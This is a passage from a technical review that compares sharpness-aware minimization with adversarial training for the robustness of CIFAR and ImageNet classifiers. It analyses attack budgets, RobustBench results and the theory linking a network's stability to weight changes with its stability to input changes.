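Neither Wei and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested SAM at 4/255 or 8/255, and Wang and colleagues retested it in 2026 only at the small budgets. Results for standard training suggest what tests at the larger budgets would find. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, ran AutoAttack on ResNet-18 networks at four $\ell_\infty$ budgets and averaged five runs. They used PGD at 8/255 for adversarial training.

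| Dataset and training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 91.7 | 39.2 | 6.5 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 74.4 | 68.3 | 62.1 | 49.6 | 28.4 |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 70.9 | 14.4 | 1.8 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | 54.0 | 47.1 | 40.8 | 29.8 | 14.8 |

If SAM lets a CIFAR-10 network withstand a perturbation budget about 1.4 times as large as standard training does, its robust accuracy at 4/255 should be similar to that of a standard network at 2.8/255, where accuracy is below 6.5%. At 8/255, it should be practically zero. These estimates are extrapolated from very small budgets, and a single AutoAttack run on a SAM network would settle whether they hold.

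The range in which SAM can help is probably even narrower for larger images. Redgrave and Czajka also tested networks on photographs of 200 bird species, at 224 by 224 pixels. A standard ResNet-50 with 73.7% clean accuracy fell to 0.15% at 1/255. These images contain 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, and small changes to many inputs add up, as Goodfellow and colleagues predicted with their linear argument. A factor of 1.4 would make almost no difference here, because the standard network already gets nearly every image wrong at a change of one colour level. The adversarially trained network kept 27.8% accuracy at 1/255, although its clean accuracy was only 34.6%.

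Tiny budgets still matter because people can miss such small changes. Redgrave and Czajka showed 330 people 50 bird photographs each and asked them to judge whether each one had been altered. The participants almost always missed changes of 1/255, but they recognized most images altered by 4/255 and over 80% of those altered by 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that small changes are more dangerous where a human operator might catch the large ones. The participants knew to look for alterations, so a busy operator would probably miss more. The result justifies testing at 1/255 and 2/255, but adversarial training is far ahead of SAM at those budgets too.

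### Better attacks at the same budget

An attack can also be stronger because it searches better within the same budget. Such attacks do not clearly reduce SAM's lead over standard training. In Zhang and colleagues' tests at an $\ell_2$ budget of 32/255, switching from ten-step PGD to AutoAttack increased SAM's lead over SGD by 3.0 points on CIFAR-10 and reduced it by 0.8 points on CIFAR-100.

AutoAttack widens the gap between SAM and adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the network that Zhang and colleagues adversarially trained with an $\ell_2$ budget of 128/255 scored 84.8% under both PGD and AutoAttack, while SAM at $\rho = 0.4$ dropped from 58.6% under PGD to 51.8% under AutoAttack. Adversarial training's lead therefore rose from 26.2 points to 33.0. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 26.3 to 32.1. Ten steps of PGD apparently find nearly all the errors that AutoAttack can find in an adversarially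 trained network, but miss a fair number in a SAM network. Wei and colleagues used only PGD, so their tables probably make SAM look somewhat closer to adversarial training than it is.

Adversarially trained networks also did better against attacks they had not been trained on. On CIFAR-10, the network trained at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 kept 82.0% accuracy under StAdv, which bends the image, compared with 54.9% for SAM. Under Pixle, which rearranges pixels, the scores were 26.9% and 14.3%. On CIFAR-100, however, SAM at $\rho = 0.5$ scored 8.1% under Pixle, higher than all four $\ell_\infty$-trained networks. Only the network trained at an $\ell_2$ budget of 128/255 did clearly better, at 10.5%.

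### Adversarial training at a tiny budget

Researchers usually compare SAM with adversarial training at 8/255 and conclude that robustness requires giving up ten or more points of clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues open their paper with such a comparison on CIFAR-100. Their two adversarially trained networks have clean accuracies of 58.3% and 64.2%, against 78.7% for SAM, and they call this loss too large to accept in practice. But they trained those networks against $\ell_\infty$ changes of 8/255 and $\ell_2$ changes of 128/255, then tested with an $\ell_2$ change of only 32/255. The training that lowered clean accuracy also gave protection against larger changes, which the test did not measure.

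A fairer comparison for SAM is a network adversarially trained on changes as small as those in the test. Wei and colleagues' mildest adversarial training used an $\ell_2$ budget of 16/255, which changes each value by less than a third of a colour level when spread evenly across the image. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network had a clean accuracy of 94.5%, compared with 94.7% for SAM at $\rho = 0.4$ and 94.6% for standard training. These differences are within the variation between runs. Its robust accuracy was 82.2% at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 1/255 and 61.7% at 2/255, compared with 56.1% and 15.6% for SAM.

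This result is the strongest evidence against the claim that SAM can replace adversarial training when clean accuracy must not fall. Neither method lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but against $\ell_\infty$ attacks of size 2/255, adversarial training improves on standard training by 52.8 points and SAM by 6.7. The adversarially trained network also resisted attacks well beyond the size it was trained on, since an $\ell_\infty$ change of 2/255 can have an $\ell_2$ norm about seven times that of the largest perturbation used in training.

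Wei and colleagues cite $\ell_\infty$ training at 1/255 as evidence that even mild adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. Training with the milder $\ell_2$ budget of 16/255 lowered it by only 2.1 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.1 point on CIFAR-10.

SAM has a better case on CIFAR-100. There, the mildest adversarially trained network reached 74.8% clean accuracy, 3.9 points below SAM at $\rho = 0.4$. In return, it scored 52.8% at 1/255 and 31.4% at 2/255, against SAM's 28.3% and 6.5%. Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with AutoAttack at an $\ell_2$ budget of 32/255:

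| Training on CIFAR-100 | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 76.5 | 11.4 |
| SAM, $\rho = 0.4$ | 78.7 | 25.4 |
| SAM, $\rho = 0.5$ | 77.8 | 30.1 |
| Adversarial, $\ell_2$ 16/255 | 74.3 | 57.9 |
| Adversarial, $\ell_2$ 128/255 | 64.2 | 57.5 |
| Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ 1/255 | 72.1 | 58.6 |
| Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 58.3 | 52.4 |

Training at 16/255 gave the same robust accuracy as training at 128/255, and clean accuracy was ten points higher. A user who needs protection only at this budget has no reason to train at 128/255. The conference paper tests CIFAR-10 at small budgets only with PGD, but the CIFAR-100 results suggest that AutoAttack would not change those results much.

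Which network is better on average depends on how many inputs an attacker changes. If that share is $q$, a network with clean accuracy $C$ and robust accuracy $R$ classifies a fraction $(1-q)\,C + q\,R$ of all inputs correctly. Adversarial training then beats SAM when

$$q > \frac{\Delta C}{\Delta C + \Delta R},$$

where $\Delta C$ is SAM's lead in clean accuracy and $\Delta R$ is adversarial training's lead in robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, SAM at $\rho = 0.2$ has 1.0 point more clean accuracy than the mildest adversarially trained network and 33.3 points less robust accuracy at 1/255, so the threshold is about 3%. On CIFAR-100, with SAM at $\rho = 0.4$, it is about 14%.

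Most image classifiers probably face attacks on far fewer than 3% of their inputs, and for them SAM gives more correct answers overall. But average accuracy is the wrong measure if the attacked inputs are the ones that matter, as with a content filter, where an attacker may need to get only one forbidden image through.

How much clean accuracy adversarial training loses also depends on the method. Redgrave and Czajka restricted the training attack to pixels that a separate network considered unimportant. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this raised clean accuracy from 74.4% to 82.3% and robust accuracy at 8/255 from 28.4% to 35.1%. In a larger WideResNet, it raised clean accuracy by 2.2 points but lowered robust accuracy at 8/255 by 9.0 points.

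### Segmentation and common corruptions

SAM comes closest to adversarial training in one of Zhang and colleagues' segmentation experiments. On the Stanford background dataset, the best adversarially trained network scored 59.0 under an $\ell_\infty$ attack at 1/255, and SAM at $\rho = 0.02$ scored 58.7 with a clean score 4.9 points higher. But the attack did little harm to any network, lowering the SGD network's score only from 64.0 to 57.3, so a defence had little room to help. On VOC2012, where the attack did more damage, adversarial training at an $\ell_2$ budget of 64/255 scored 56.9 under attack and SAM scored 40.4, though adversarial training's clean score was 8.3 points lower.

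Zhang and colleagues also report that SAM is far better than adversarial training on common corruptions such as fog and snow. SAM at $\rho = 0.3$ had an average accuracy of 32.6% over nine kinds of corruption from CIFAR-10C, compared with 15.7% and 23.1% for two adversarially trained networks. Ordinary SAM did worse than standard training with SGD, which got 34.9%, although the variants ASAM and ESAM did slightly better.

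These corruption results are hard to believe. A network that correctly classifies 84.5% of clean images and 82% of StAdv images should not drop to 15.7%, close to the 10% expected from guessing, under medium-severity corruptions such as fog or blur. A fault in how the corrupted images were prepared seems more likely, and the test is weak evidence for SAM until someone repeats it.

### The cost argument

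Ten-step adversarial training needs about five times as much computation as SAM. For the small ResNet-18 that Wang and colleagues timed, this would mean a little over an hour of training instead of about 15 minutes. For a network that takes weeks to train, the same factor could make adversarial training impractical.

Single-step adversarial training takes about as much compute as SAM, which removes most of SAM's compute advantage. It can also give substantial robustness at 8/255, where SAM probably offers none, though it greatly lowers clean accuracy. The sudden collapse in robustness that Wong and colleagues observed with large training steps should be much less likely at a tiny perturbation budget, because the loss curves little over such a short distance and a single gradient step closely approximates the worst perturbation. Neither Wei and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tried single-step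 training at such a budget, so they didn't compare SAM with its closest competitor in compute.

Zhang and colleagues claim that the fastest versions of SAM are faster than single-step adversarial training, but they support this by citing two methods, one of them LookSAM, and give no timings of their own. They did not test the robustness of either method. Models trained with ESAM, the efficient variant they did test, are still far less robust than adversarially trained models. Nobody has yet shown that a version of SAM faster than single-step adversarial training keeps the gain in robustness.

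### Adversarial weight perturbation

SAM and adversarial training are not mutually exclusive. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2020, changes the inputs and the weights together:

$$\min_w \; \max_{\|v\|\le\rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(w+v;\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

Each AWP update first attacks the images, then shifts the weights in the direction that raises the loss on the attacked images. It computes the gradient at the shifted weights and applies it to the original weights, as SAM does. Zhang and colleagues compared AWP with SAM and ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. The SAM scores match those in their main table, so the attack presumably used the same $\ell_2$ budget of 32/255.

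| Training | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| SAM, $\rho = 0.4$ | 94.7 | 51.8 |
| Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 84.5 | 79.5 |
| AWP, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 82.0 | 80.1 |
| Adversarial, $\ell_2$ 128/255 | 89.2 | 84.8 |
| AWP, $\ell_2$ 128/255 | 89.7 | 86.3 |

Weight perturbation raised robust accuracy by 20.1 points over SGD when used alone, in SAM, but by only 0.6 and 1.5 points in the two cases where it was added to adversarial training. The test left adversarial training almost no room for improvement, since the $\ell_2$-trained network under attack still correctly classified about 95% of the images it got right without the attack. The test therefore can't show whether adversarial training already provides whatever SAM provides. The same comparison at 8/255, where adversarially trained networks still make many errors, would be much more informative.

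Clean accuracy fell by 2.5 points in the $\ell_\infty$ case and rose by 0.5 in the $\ell_2$ case. Zhang and colleagues stress that SAM is more accurate than AWP on clean images and attribute this to training on natural images. That is probably right for budgets of 8/255 and 128/255. They did not try AWP at 16/255, where the attacked images are nearly identical to the natural ones and SAM's usual benefit to clean accuracy might offset the small loss from adversarial training.

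### The RobustBench leaders

RobustBench tracks the progress of adversarial training at budgets where SAM is untested. Bunzel reviewed its models in July 2026, when the newest entry dated from 2024. The table lists clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack, for the most robust model in each category and for the average model.

| Test | Most robust model | Average |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 93.6 / 75.3 | 87.5 / 53.4 |
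| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 95.5 / 87.3 | 91.8 / 76.4 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 75.1 / 44.8 | 66.6 / 32.1 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 78.8 / 62.1 | 73.1 / 46.7 |

All four leaders are adversarially trained networks with the same finishing step, described in *MeanSparse* (2024), which suppresses small deviations of the network's internal features from their average values. This step contributes only a little of the robustness, and adversarial training provides the rest. For the CIFAR-10 leader at 8/255, a WideResNet-94-16, the finishing step raised accuracy under 50-step PGD from 76.4% to 78.2% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.05 points.

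The leading $\ell_2$ model and the best SAM network in Zhang and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 table both reach 95.5% accuracy on clean images. The leading model keeps 87.3% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, while SAM with $\rho = 0.4$ keeps 51.8% at about a quarter of that budget. The comparison is not like for like, because the leading model is a much larger network. It still shows that a CIFAR-10 model can combine high clean accuracy with real robustness, given enough compute for training.

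The drop in clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 remains substantial, though smaller than Bunzel suggests. He puts the leader 20.2 points below an undefended network of similar design, but that gap implies a reference accuracy of 95.34%, which is the substitute network's accuracy on CIFAR-10. The leader is 5.6 points below the 80.75% he lists for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100. The same mistake probably inflates his average drop of 17.5 points on this dataset. The average is 14.0 points for the ten models he could match to exactly the same architecture.

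### What a fair test would include

A fair test would run AutoAttack on every network at a series of budgets, from a fraction of 1/255 up to 8/255, and report accuracy at each one. It would cover both norms and state every attack setting, including step sizes. It would also use a second dataset with larger images, since budgets that leave a standard CIFAR-10 network with some accuracy can reduce a standard bird classifier's accuracy to zero.

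The test should include networks adversarially trained with $\ell_2$ budgets below 16/255. Adversarial training approaches standard training as the budget approaches zero, so budgets of 4/255 and 8/255 would show how much robustness it can add while losing half a point or one point of clean accuracy. Each budget needs both a single-step and a multi-step version. The test should also extend SAM's weight radius past 0.5, because robust accuracy was still rising there on both CIFAR datasets. The researchers should choose all these settings on held-out images and compare networks with equal training time, which would give standard training twice as many epochs as SAM.

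SAM should also be compared with other changes to standard training that need little extra compute. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Kai Wang (2026) replaced the last layer of a normally trained ResNet-34 with one that picks the class whose centre is nearest to the image's features. Under a minimal $\ell_\infty$ attack on CIFAR-10, the usual network's accuracy collapsed while the modified network's stayed high. If replacing the last layer can provide this robustness, SAM is only one of several ways to gain robustness at tiny perturbation budgets.

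That experiment used only AutoAttack's gradient-based attack, so part of the difference may come from gradients that are hard to follow. Wang recognizes this danger for his more complex classifier built on the same idea, and attacks it with adversarial examples made on several substitute networks as well as with AutoAttack. A similar check would be useful for SAM, such as testing whether adversarial examples made on a standard network also fool the SAM network.

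On CIFAR-10, SAM exceeds 95% clean accuracy at its smaller radii, and it is an open question whether any adversarially trained ResNet-18 can do the same. If one can, and is also more robust than SAM, there is little reason to use SAM on that dataset. On CIFAR-100, SAM's 78.7% clean accuracy is higher than that of standard training, and adversarial training alone is unlikely to match it. The most useful experiment on CIFAR-100 would combine the two methods, applying SAM's weight perturbation while training on images attacked with an $\ell_2$ budget of 16/255 or less, and measure how much of SAM's clean accuracy the combination keeps.

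## How stability to weight changes carries over to input changes

SAM trains a network to tolerate changes to its weights, but the experiments above measure how well it tolerates changes to its inputs. Zhang and colleagues connect the two through a single linear layer, which multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. If an attacker changes the input by $d$, the layer's output becomes $Wx + Wd$. If SAM changes the weights by $D$, the output becomes $Wx + Dx$. In both cases the later layers receive $Wx$ plus a small disturbance, so a network that tolerates the disturbance from SAM may also tolerate the one from the attacker.

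Zhang and colleagues offer this duality as an intuition and do not quantify it, so their argument does not establish how large an input change a given weight radius covers.

### One linear layer and one example

For a given input $x$ and input change $d$, a weight change has the same effect if $Dx = Wd$. Many matrices satisfy this, and the smallest is

$$D = \frac{W d\, x^{\top}}{\|x\|^2}.$$

Multiplying by $x$ confirms it, because $x^{\top}x = \|x\|^2$ cancels the denominator and leaves $Wd$. SAM measures a weight change by its Euclidean length over all entries, which here is

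$$\|D\| = \frac{\|Wd\|}{\|x\|}.$$

No smaller change can work, since $Dx$ is never longer than $\|D\|\,\|x\|$.

Take a layer that leaves its first input alone and doubles its second, so $W = \operatorname{diag}(1, 2)$, with $x = (3, 4)$ and $d = (0, 0.1)$. The output is $(3, 8)$ before the attack and $(3, 8.2)$ after it, so $Wd = (0, 0.2)$. The length of $x$ is 5, and the formula gives

$$D = \frac{1}{25}\begin{pmatrix}0\\0.2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3 & 4\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 0.024 & 0.032\end{pmatrix}.$$

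With the original input and the changed weights, the second output is $0.024 \times 3 + 2.032 \times 4 = 8.2$, the same as under the attack. The size of $D$ is $0.2/5 = 0.04$, so an input change of length 0.1 corresponds to a weight change of length 0.04.

Now suppose the loss on this one example stays low for every change to $W$ of size at most $\rho$. It then also stays low for every input change with $\|Wd\|/\|x\| \le \rho$. If $\|W\|$ is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector, this condition holds whenever

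$$\|d\| \le \frac{\rho\,\|x\|}{\|W\|}.$$

In the example $\|W\| = 2$, so a weight radius of 0.04 covers every input change of length up to $0.04 \times 5/2 = 0.1$. The change $d$ has this length and points in the direction that $W$ stretches most. Along the first coordinate, changes up to 0.2 are safe.

For a real SAM network, this formula greatly overestimates the safe radius. A CIFAR-10 image with colour values around 0.5 has a length of about 28. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, measured a first-layer norm of about 2.3 in a small trained network. With these values and $\rho = 0.4$, the safe $\ell_2$ radius would be about 4.9, almost 40 times the budget of 32/255 at which Zhang and colleagues' SAM network misclassifies nearly half of its images. Even if the norm were ten times larger, the radius would be about four times that budget.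 Since the algebra is correct, the assumption that SAM keeps the loss on each example low for every first-layer change of size $\rho$ must be false.

### The first layer of a deep network

The identity carries over to a deep network whose first layer is fully connected, because such a network depends on the image only through $W_1x$, where $W_1$ is the first layer's weight matrix. Ma and Ying use the same smallest weight change in one of their proofs, although their printed formula has a stray transpose. Their central result concerns gradients. Let $f$ be the network's output, here a single number, and let $u$ be its gradient with respect to $W_1x$. Then

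$$\nabla_{W_1} f = u\,x^{\top}, \qquad \nabla_x f = W_1^{\top}u.$$

The weight gradient has length $\|u\|\,\|x\|$, and the input gradient has length at most $\|W_1\|\,\|u\|$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\|\nabla_x f\| \le \frac{\|W_1\|}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_{W_1} f\|.$$

In the two-input example, if $f$ is the second output, the weight gradient has length 5 and the input gradient has length 2, which equals the bound of $(2/5)\times 5$. If $f$ is the first output, the input gradient has length 1, but the bound is still 2.

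Ma and Ying then connect this relation to flatness, for a network that fits every training example exactly under a squared loss. The second derivative of a squared error has one part built from first derivatives and another part multiplied by the error itself, which is now zero. The trace of the Hessian, the sum of its eigenvalues, therefore equals the average squared length of the weight gradient of $f$. Writing $S$ for this trace and $n$ for the number of training examples, the result is

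$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \|\nabla_x f(x_i)\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{\|W_1\|^2}{\min_i\|x_i\|^2}\; S.$$

A flat minimum thus limits how fast the output $f$ can change around the training images. This bound is more useful than one on the loss, because the gradient of the loss vanishes at a perfect fit no matter how fragile the network is.

Ma and Ying developed this theory for SGD, and their experiments don't include SAM. They trained a fully connected network on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and the convolutional network VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate and batch size. On both datasets, networks with small weight gradients also had small input gradients. Large learning rates and small batches tended to reduce both gradients, which fits the earlier observation that ordinary training choices can change robustness at tiny perturbation budgets.

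The theory explains why flatness should help, but its explicit limit on how much the output can change within the safe radius is far too loose to predict the size of the benefit. In its simplest form, the limit contains the factor $\sqrt{4nw/\eta}$, where $n$ is the number of images, $w$ the number of weights and $\eta$ the learning rate. For 50,000 images, 11 million weights and a learning rate of 0.1, this factor is about 4.7 million. Versions that assume a stronger kind of stability have smaller factors.

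Convolutional layers cause a more basic problem because they apply the same few weights at every position in the image, while the derivation above treats every entry of $W_1$ as a separate weight. Ma and Ying still count convolutional networks among those their theory covers. The first layer of the PreActResNet-18 that Zhang and colleagues tested has 1,728 weights and produces 65,536 outputs. An attacker can change the image's 3,072 colour values independently, and adjusting the 1,728 shared weights cannot reproduce most of those changes.

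The gradient relation can fail too. Suppose a network multiplies two pixels by the same weight $k$ and subtracts one result from the other, so $f = kx_1 - kx_2$. At $x = (1, 1)$, the gradient with respect to $k$ is $x_1 - x_2 = 0$, but the input gradient is $(k, -k)$, so changing the pixels in opposite directions still changes the output. For convolutional networks, then, the correlation that Ma and Ying measured is better evidence than their inequality.

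### Later bounds and what the experiments found

Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, extended the bound to networks with several outputs. They measure input sensitivity by the largest rate at which the outputs can change when the input moves in any direction, averaged over the training examples. They call this the maximum local sensitivity (MLS) and show that

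$$\text{MLS} \le \|W_1\|\,\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{1}{\|x_i\|^2}}\;\sqrt{S}.$$

The average over examples replaces Ma and Ying's minimum, so that one unusually dark image can no longer dominate the bound. Chen and colleagues also derive a version for the whole network. It adds up the sensitivity of the output to the input of every layer, and its bound uses the weight norms and input lengths of all layers:

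$$\sum_{l}\text{MLS}_l \le \sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{l}\frac{\|W_l\|^2}{\|x_i^l\|^2}}\;\sqrt{S}.$$

Here $x_i^l$ is the input to layer $l$ for example $i$. A residual block adds its own input to the output of its layers, so part of an input change bypasses the layers, and changing the block's weights can't reproduce that part. The corresponding bound has an extra term, the norm of the last layer's weights, that flatness doesn't control.

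Chen and colleagues followed VGG-11 during training on CIFAR-10 and found that, once the training loss was close to zero, sharpness and MLS fell together. They then trained 100 networks for each of three designs: VGG-11, a four-layer fully connected network on FashionMNIST, and the small convolutional network LeNet. The networks differed in learning rate, batch size and random starting point. In all three groups, flatter networks were less sensitive to their inputs.

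Among the fully connected networks, the single-layer bound was negatively correlated with MLS, the sensitivity it limits. Sharpness alone was positively correlated with MLS, so the negative correlation must come from the factor that multiplies sharpness in the bound, which combines the first-layer norm and the input lengths. The whole-network bound was positively correlated with the corresponding sensitivity in every experiment.

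Chen and colleagues also checked where the single-layer bound loses accuracy. In the fully connected network, by far the largest gap came from replacing the gradient for the first layer's weights with the gradient for all the weights. The bound correlated positively with MLS before that replacement and negatively after it. This makes SAM's robustness harder to explain, because SAM acts on the sharpness of the whole network, while the quantity that best tracks input sensitivity is specific to the first layer.

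Chen and colleagues found a similar result in a wider comparison of 181 pretrained vision transformers and their variants. Sharpness and input sensitivity rose together only after sharpness was adjusted for the size of the weights and sensitivity for the size of the inputs. Even then, some families of models, such as MobileViT, lay far from the trend.

Two limitations of the bounds matter for robust accuracy. First, they assume a squared loss close to zero, but image classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, for which large weights can make a solution look flat when it isn't. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem with the transformers by computing sharpness from a squared loss after training. Second, the bounds apply to training images, while robust accuracy is measured on test images. On held-out images, sharpness and MLS both rose as VGG-11 trained, and sharpness was highest for misclassified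 images.

A model can become less sensitive to input changes without becoming more robust. For example, halving all the weights and biases of the last layer halves how fast the scores change with the input, but it also halves the gap between the top two scores. An attacker therefore still needs the same input change to alter the prediction.

Other researchers have linked weights and inputs without starting from the first layer. In *On progressive sharpening, flat minima and generalisation*, MacDonald, Valmadre and Lucey (2023) assume, based on measurements of trained networks, that the curvature of the loss is related to how fast outputs change with inputs. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) gives a theorem that matches a ball of weight changes with a ball of input changes that can compensate for them, and the reverse. The radius of the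 matching ball depends on the data and on how strongly the network responds to changes. Neither approach gives a fixed conversion between weight radius and attack budget.

### One weight change for a whole batch

An attacker designs a separate change for each image. SAM applies one weight change to a whole batch, so it tests only those attacks that a single weight change can produce on all the images together. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2021), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, give an exact identity for this case. For any matrix $A$,

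$$W(x + Ax) = (W + WA)\,x.$$

Changing the weights by $WA$ therefore has the same effect as moving every input $x$ by $Ax$. Different inputs can move by different amounts, but $A$ is the same for all of them.

In the two-input example, the weight change that adds $(0, 0.1)$ to the image $(3, 4)$ adds $(0, 0.096)$ to the similar image $(4, 3)$. A single weight change can instead raise the second value of the first image by 0.1 and lower the second value of the other by 0.1, but its second row must be $(-0.2, 0.2)$. That row has a length of 0.28, seven times the 0.04 that either attack needs alone. SAM training with a radius of 0.04 therefore does not cover this pair of attacks together, although each attack alone lies within the radius.

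For a batch of $m$ orthogonal images of equal norm, reproducing $m$ separate attacks of equal strength requires a weight change $\sqrt m$ times as large as reproducing one, or about 11 times as large for 128 images. The factor can be much larger when the images are similar and the attacks differ, as the example shows. By the same argument, SAM should protect better against a single pattern added to every image than against changes tailored to each image.

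Averaging weakens the link further. A weight change aimed at one image lies within SAM's radius, but SAM responds to the average loss over the batch. If the probability of the correct class falls from 0.9 to 0.1 for one image out of 128, that image's loss rises by 2.2 and the average by only 0.017. A network can therefore have a very flat average loss and still misclassify an individual image after a small change.

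How much individual images count depends on how many of them share a weight change. *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2022) describes $m$-sharpness, a measure that computes sharpness separately for each batch of $m$ examples and then averages it. Luo, Harandi and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise*, analysed its role in training. For a simplified SAM that does not rescale the gradient to a fixed length, they show that the method approximately adds the penalty

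$$\frac{\rho}{2}\Big(\|\nabla L\|^2 + \frac{1}{m}\operatorname{tr}V\Big)$$

to the loss. Here $\nabla L$ is the average weight gradient over the training set, and $\operatorname{tr}V$ measures how much the gradients of individual examples differ from it.

The average squared gradient of individual examples is $\|\nabla L\|^2 + \operatorname{tr}V$, so at $m = 1$ the simplified SAM penalizes the length of each example's loss gradient. At $m = 128$, the $\operatorname{tr}V$ term, which comes from differences between examples, has 1/128 of the weight it has at $m = 1$, because individual gradients largely cancel in the average. Ma and Ying's relation involves the gradient of the output, which the penalty affects only indirectly, even at $m = 1$. Under a squared loss, an example's loss gradient is its output gradient multiplied by its error, so the penalty shrinks toward zero as the error does.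 Ordinary SAM has no equally simple formula, but Luo and colleagues derive an upper bound on its penalty that contains $\operatorname{tr}V/m$ under a square root. Late in training, when the average gradient is small, this bound is smaller than at $m = 1$ by a factor of $\sqrt m$, the same factor as in the argument about separate attacks.

Clean accuracy rises steadily as $m$, the number of examples in each group used to compute the weight change, gets smaller. Using the whole training set as one group gives little or no improvement over standard training. If the duality explains SAM's robustness, robust accuracy should also rise as $m$ falls with $\rho$ fixed. Luo and colleagues note that one processor has to handle the small groups one after another, so testing this would be slow.

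### How SAM divides the radius among layers

The weight change that reproduces an attack lies entirely in the first layer. SAM's neighbourhood includes such changes, but the algorithm evaluates only one point in it, along the gradient for all the weights. The first layer receives a share of $\rho$ proportional to the length of its gradient. If all 18 layers of a network had equally long gradients, each would receive $\rho/\sqrt{18}$, or 24% of the radius.

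In very wide networks, SAM may barely perturb the first layer. Haas, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *μP²*, studied SAM in the limit of infinite width and found that it effectively perturbs only the last layer, even with the best settings. For real networks, which have finite width, this describes a tendency. It would fit the small gain of 2.4 points that Zhang and colleagues measured for the WideResNet, although their radius may also have been too small for a network of that size.

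In *Normalization Layers Are All That Sharpness-Aware Minimization Needs*, Müller, Rolnick and colleagues (2023) perturbed only the scale and shift parameters of the normalization layers, typically about 0.1% of all parameters, and could get better clean accuracy than with SAM on all the weights. They doubt that lower sharpness alone explains SAM's benefits. If tests showed that these networks withstand adversarial attacks as well as ordinary SAM networks do, that would mean perturbing the first layer's weights is not what makes SAM robust.

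### Rescaling layers

Sharpness can also change when the function does not. ReLU, the most common activation function, replaces negative values with zero, so multiplying the weights into a ReLU unit by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 leaves every output the same. Consider the smallest possible case, $f = a\max(0, bx)$ with $x = 1$:

| | $b = 1$, $a = 1$ | $b = 10$, $a = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
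| Output $f$ | 1 | 1 |
| Input gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient for the first weight, $b$ | 1 | 0.1 |
| Gradient for the second weight, $a$ | 1 | 10 |
| Sharpness $S$ (sum of squared gradients) | 2 | 100.01 |
| Bound from the first weight's gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Bound from $S$ | 1.4 | 100 |

The two networks compute the same function, so they are equally robust, but one is 50 times sharper. Ma and Ying's relation for the first layer is unaffected because the larger norm and the smaller gradient cancel. The bound becomes misleading only when the sharpness of the whole network replaces the first-layer gradient. This replacement also caused the largest gap in Chen and colleagues' tests.

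Ordinary training rarely produces such lopsided networks. Ma and Ying point out that SGD nearly preserves the balance between neighbouring ReLU layers. In their FashionMNIST network, the first-layer norm rose from 1.03 to 2.26 in the first 20,000 steps and had reached only 2.27 after 50,000. Comparisons are therefore fairly safe only between training runs of one architecture, which is probably why Chen and colleagues found no trend among the transformers before they adjusted for scale.

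Some measures of sharpness remove the problem by taking the size of the weights into account. Chen and colleagues examine one that multiplies the square root of each layer's sharpness by the norm of its weights and adds up the results. This measure equals 2 for both networks in the table, and they show that it limits the sensitivity of the output to the inputs of all layers. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) explains that ASAM applies a similar correction during training by allowing larger changes to larger weights. If weight scale were the main weakness in the link between stability to weight changes and stability to input changes, networks trained with ASAM should be more robust than those trained with SAM. They were less robust in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but ASAM's radius was probably too small for a fair comparison.

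### Identity, bound and analogy

The duality is exact for one example and a fully connected layer, where a weight change of size $\|Wd\|/\|x\|$ has the same effect on the layer's output as the input change $d$. Petzka and colleagues' version is also exact and holds for a whole batch, but only when a single matrix generates the input changes for all examples.

Ma and Ying's relation and its extensions give upper bounds on input gradients in terms of weight gradients. Small weight gradients therefore guarantee small input gradients at the training examples if the first layer's weights are separate and its norm is moderate. When weight gradients are large, input gradients can be large or small.

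The argument that SAM protects against an attacker rests on an analogy. SAM controls an average over the batch, along one direction, across all layers. The main experiments also used convolutional networks, where the identity does not hold. The correlations measured by Ma and Ying and by Chen and colleagues make the analogy plausible, but their networks were not trained with SAM.

To make the duality exact, SAM would have to compute a separate weight change for each image $x$, and only in a fully connected first layer. It would then train the network against every input change $d$ with $\|Wd\| \le \rho\|x\|$, which amounts to adversarial training with a perturbation limit that depends on the image. At $\rho = 0.4$, that limit could be several times larger than any in the adversarial training described above, and clean accuracy would probably fall sharply. Ordinary SAM can use such a large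 radius without losing clean accuracy because it enforces only a small part of the robustness to input changes that exact duality would imply.

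## The argument that SAM favours robust features

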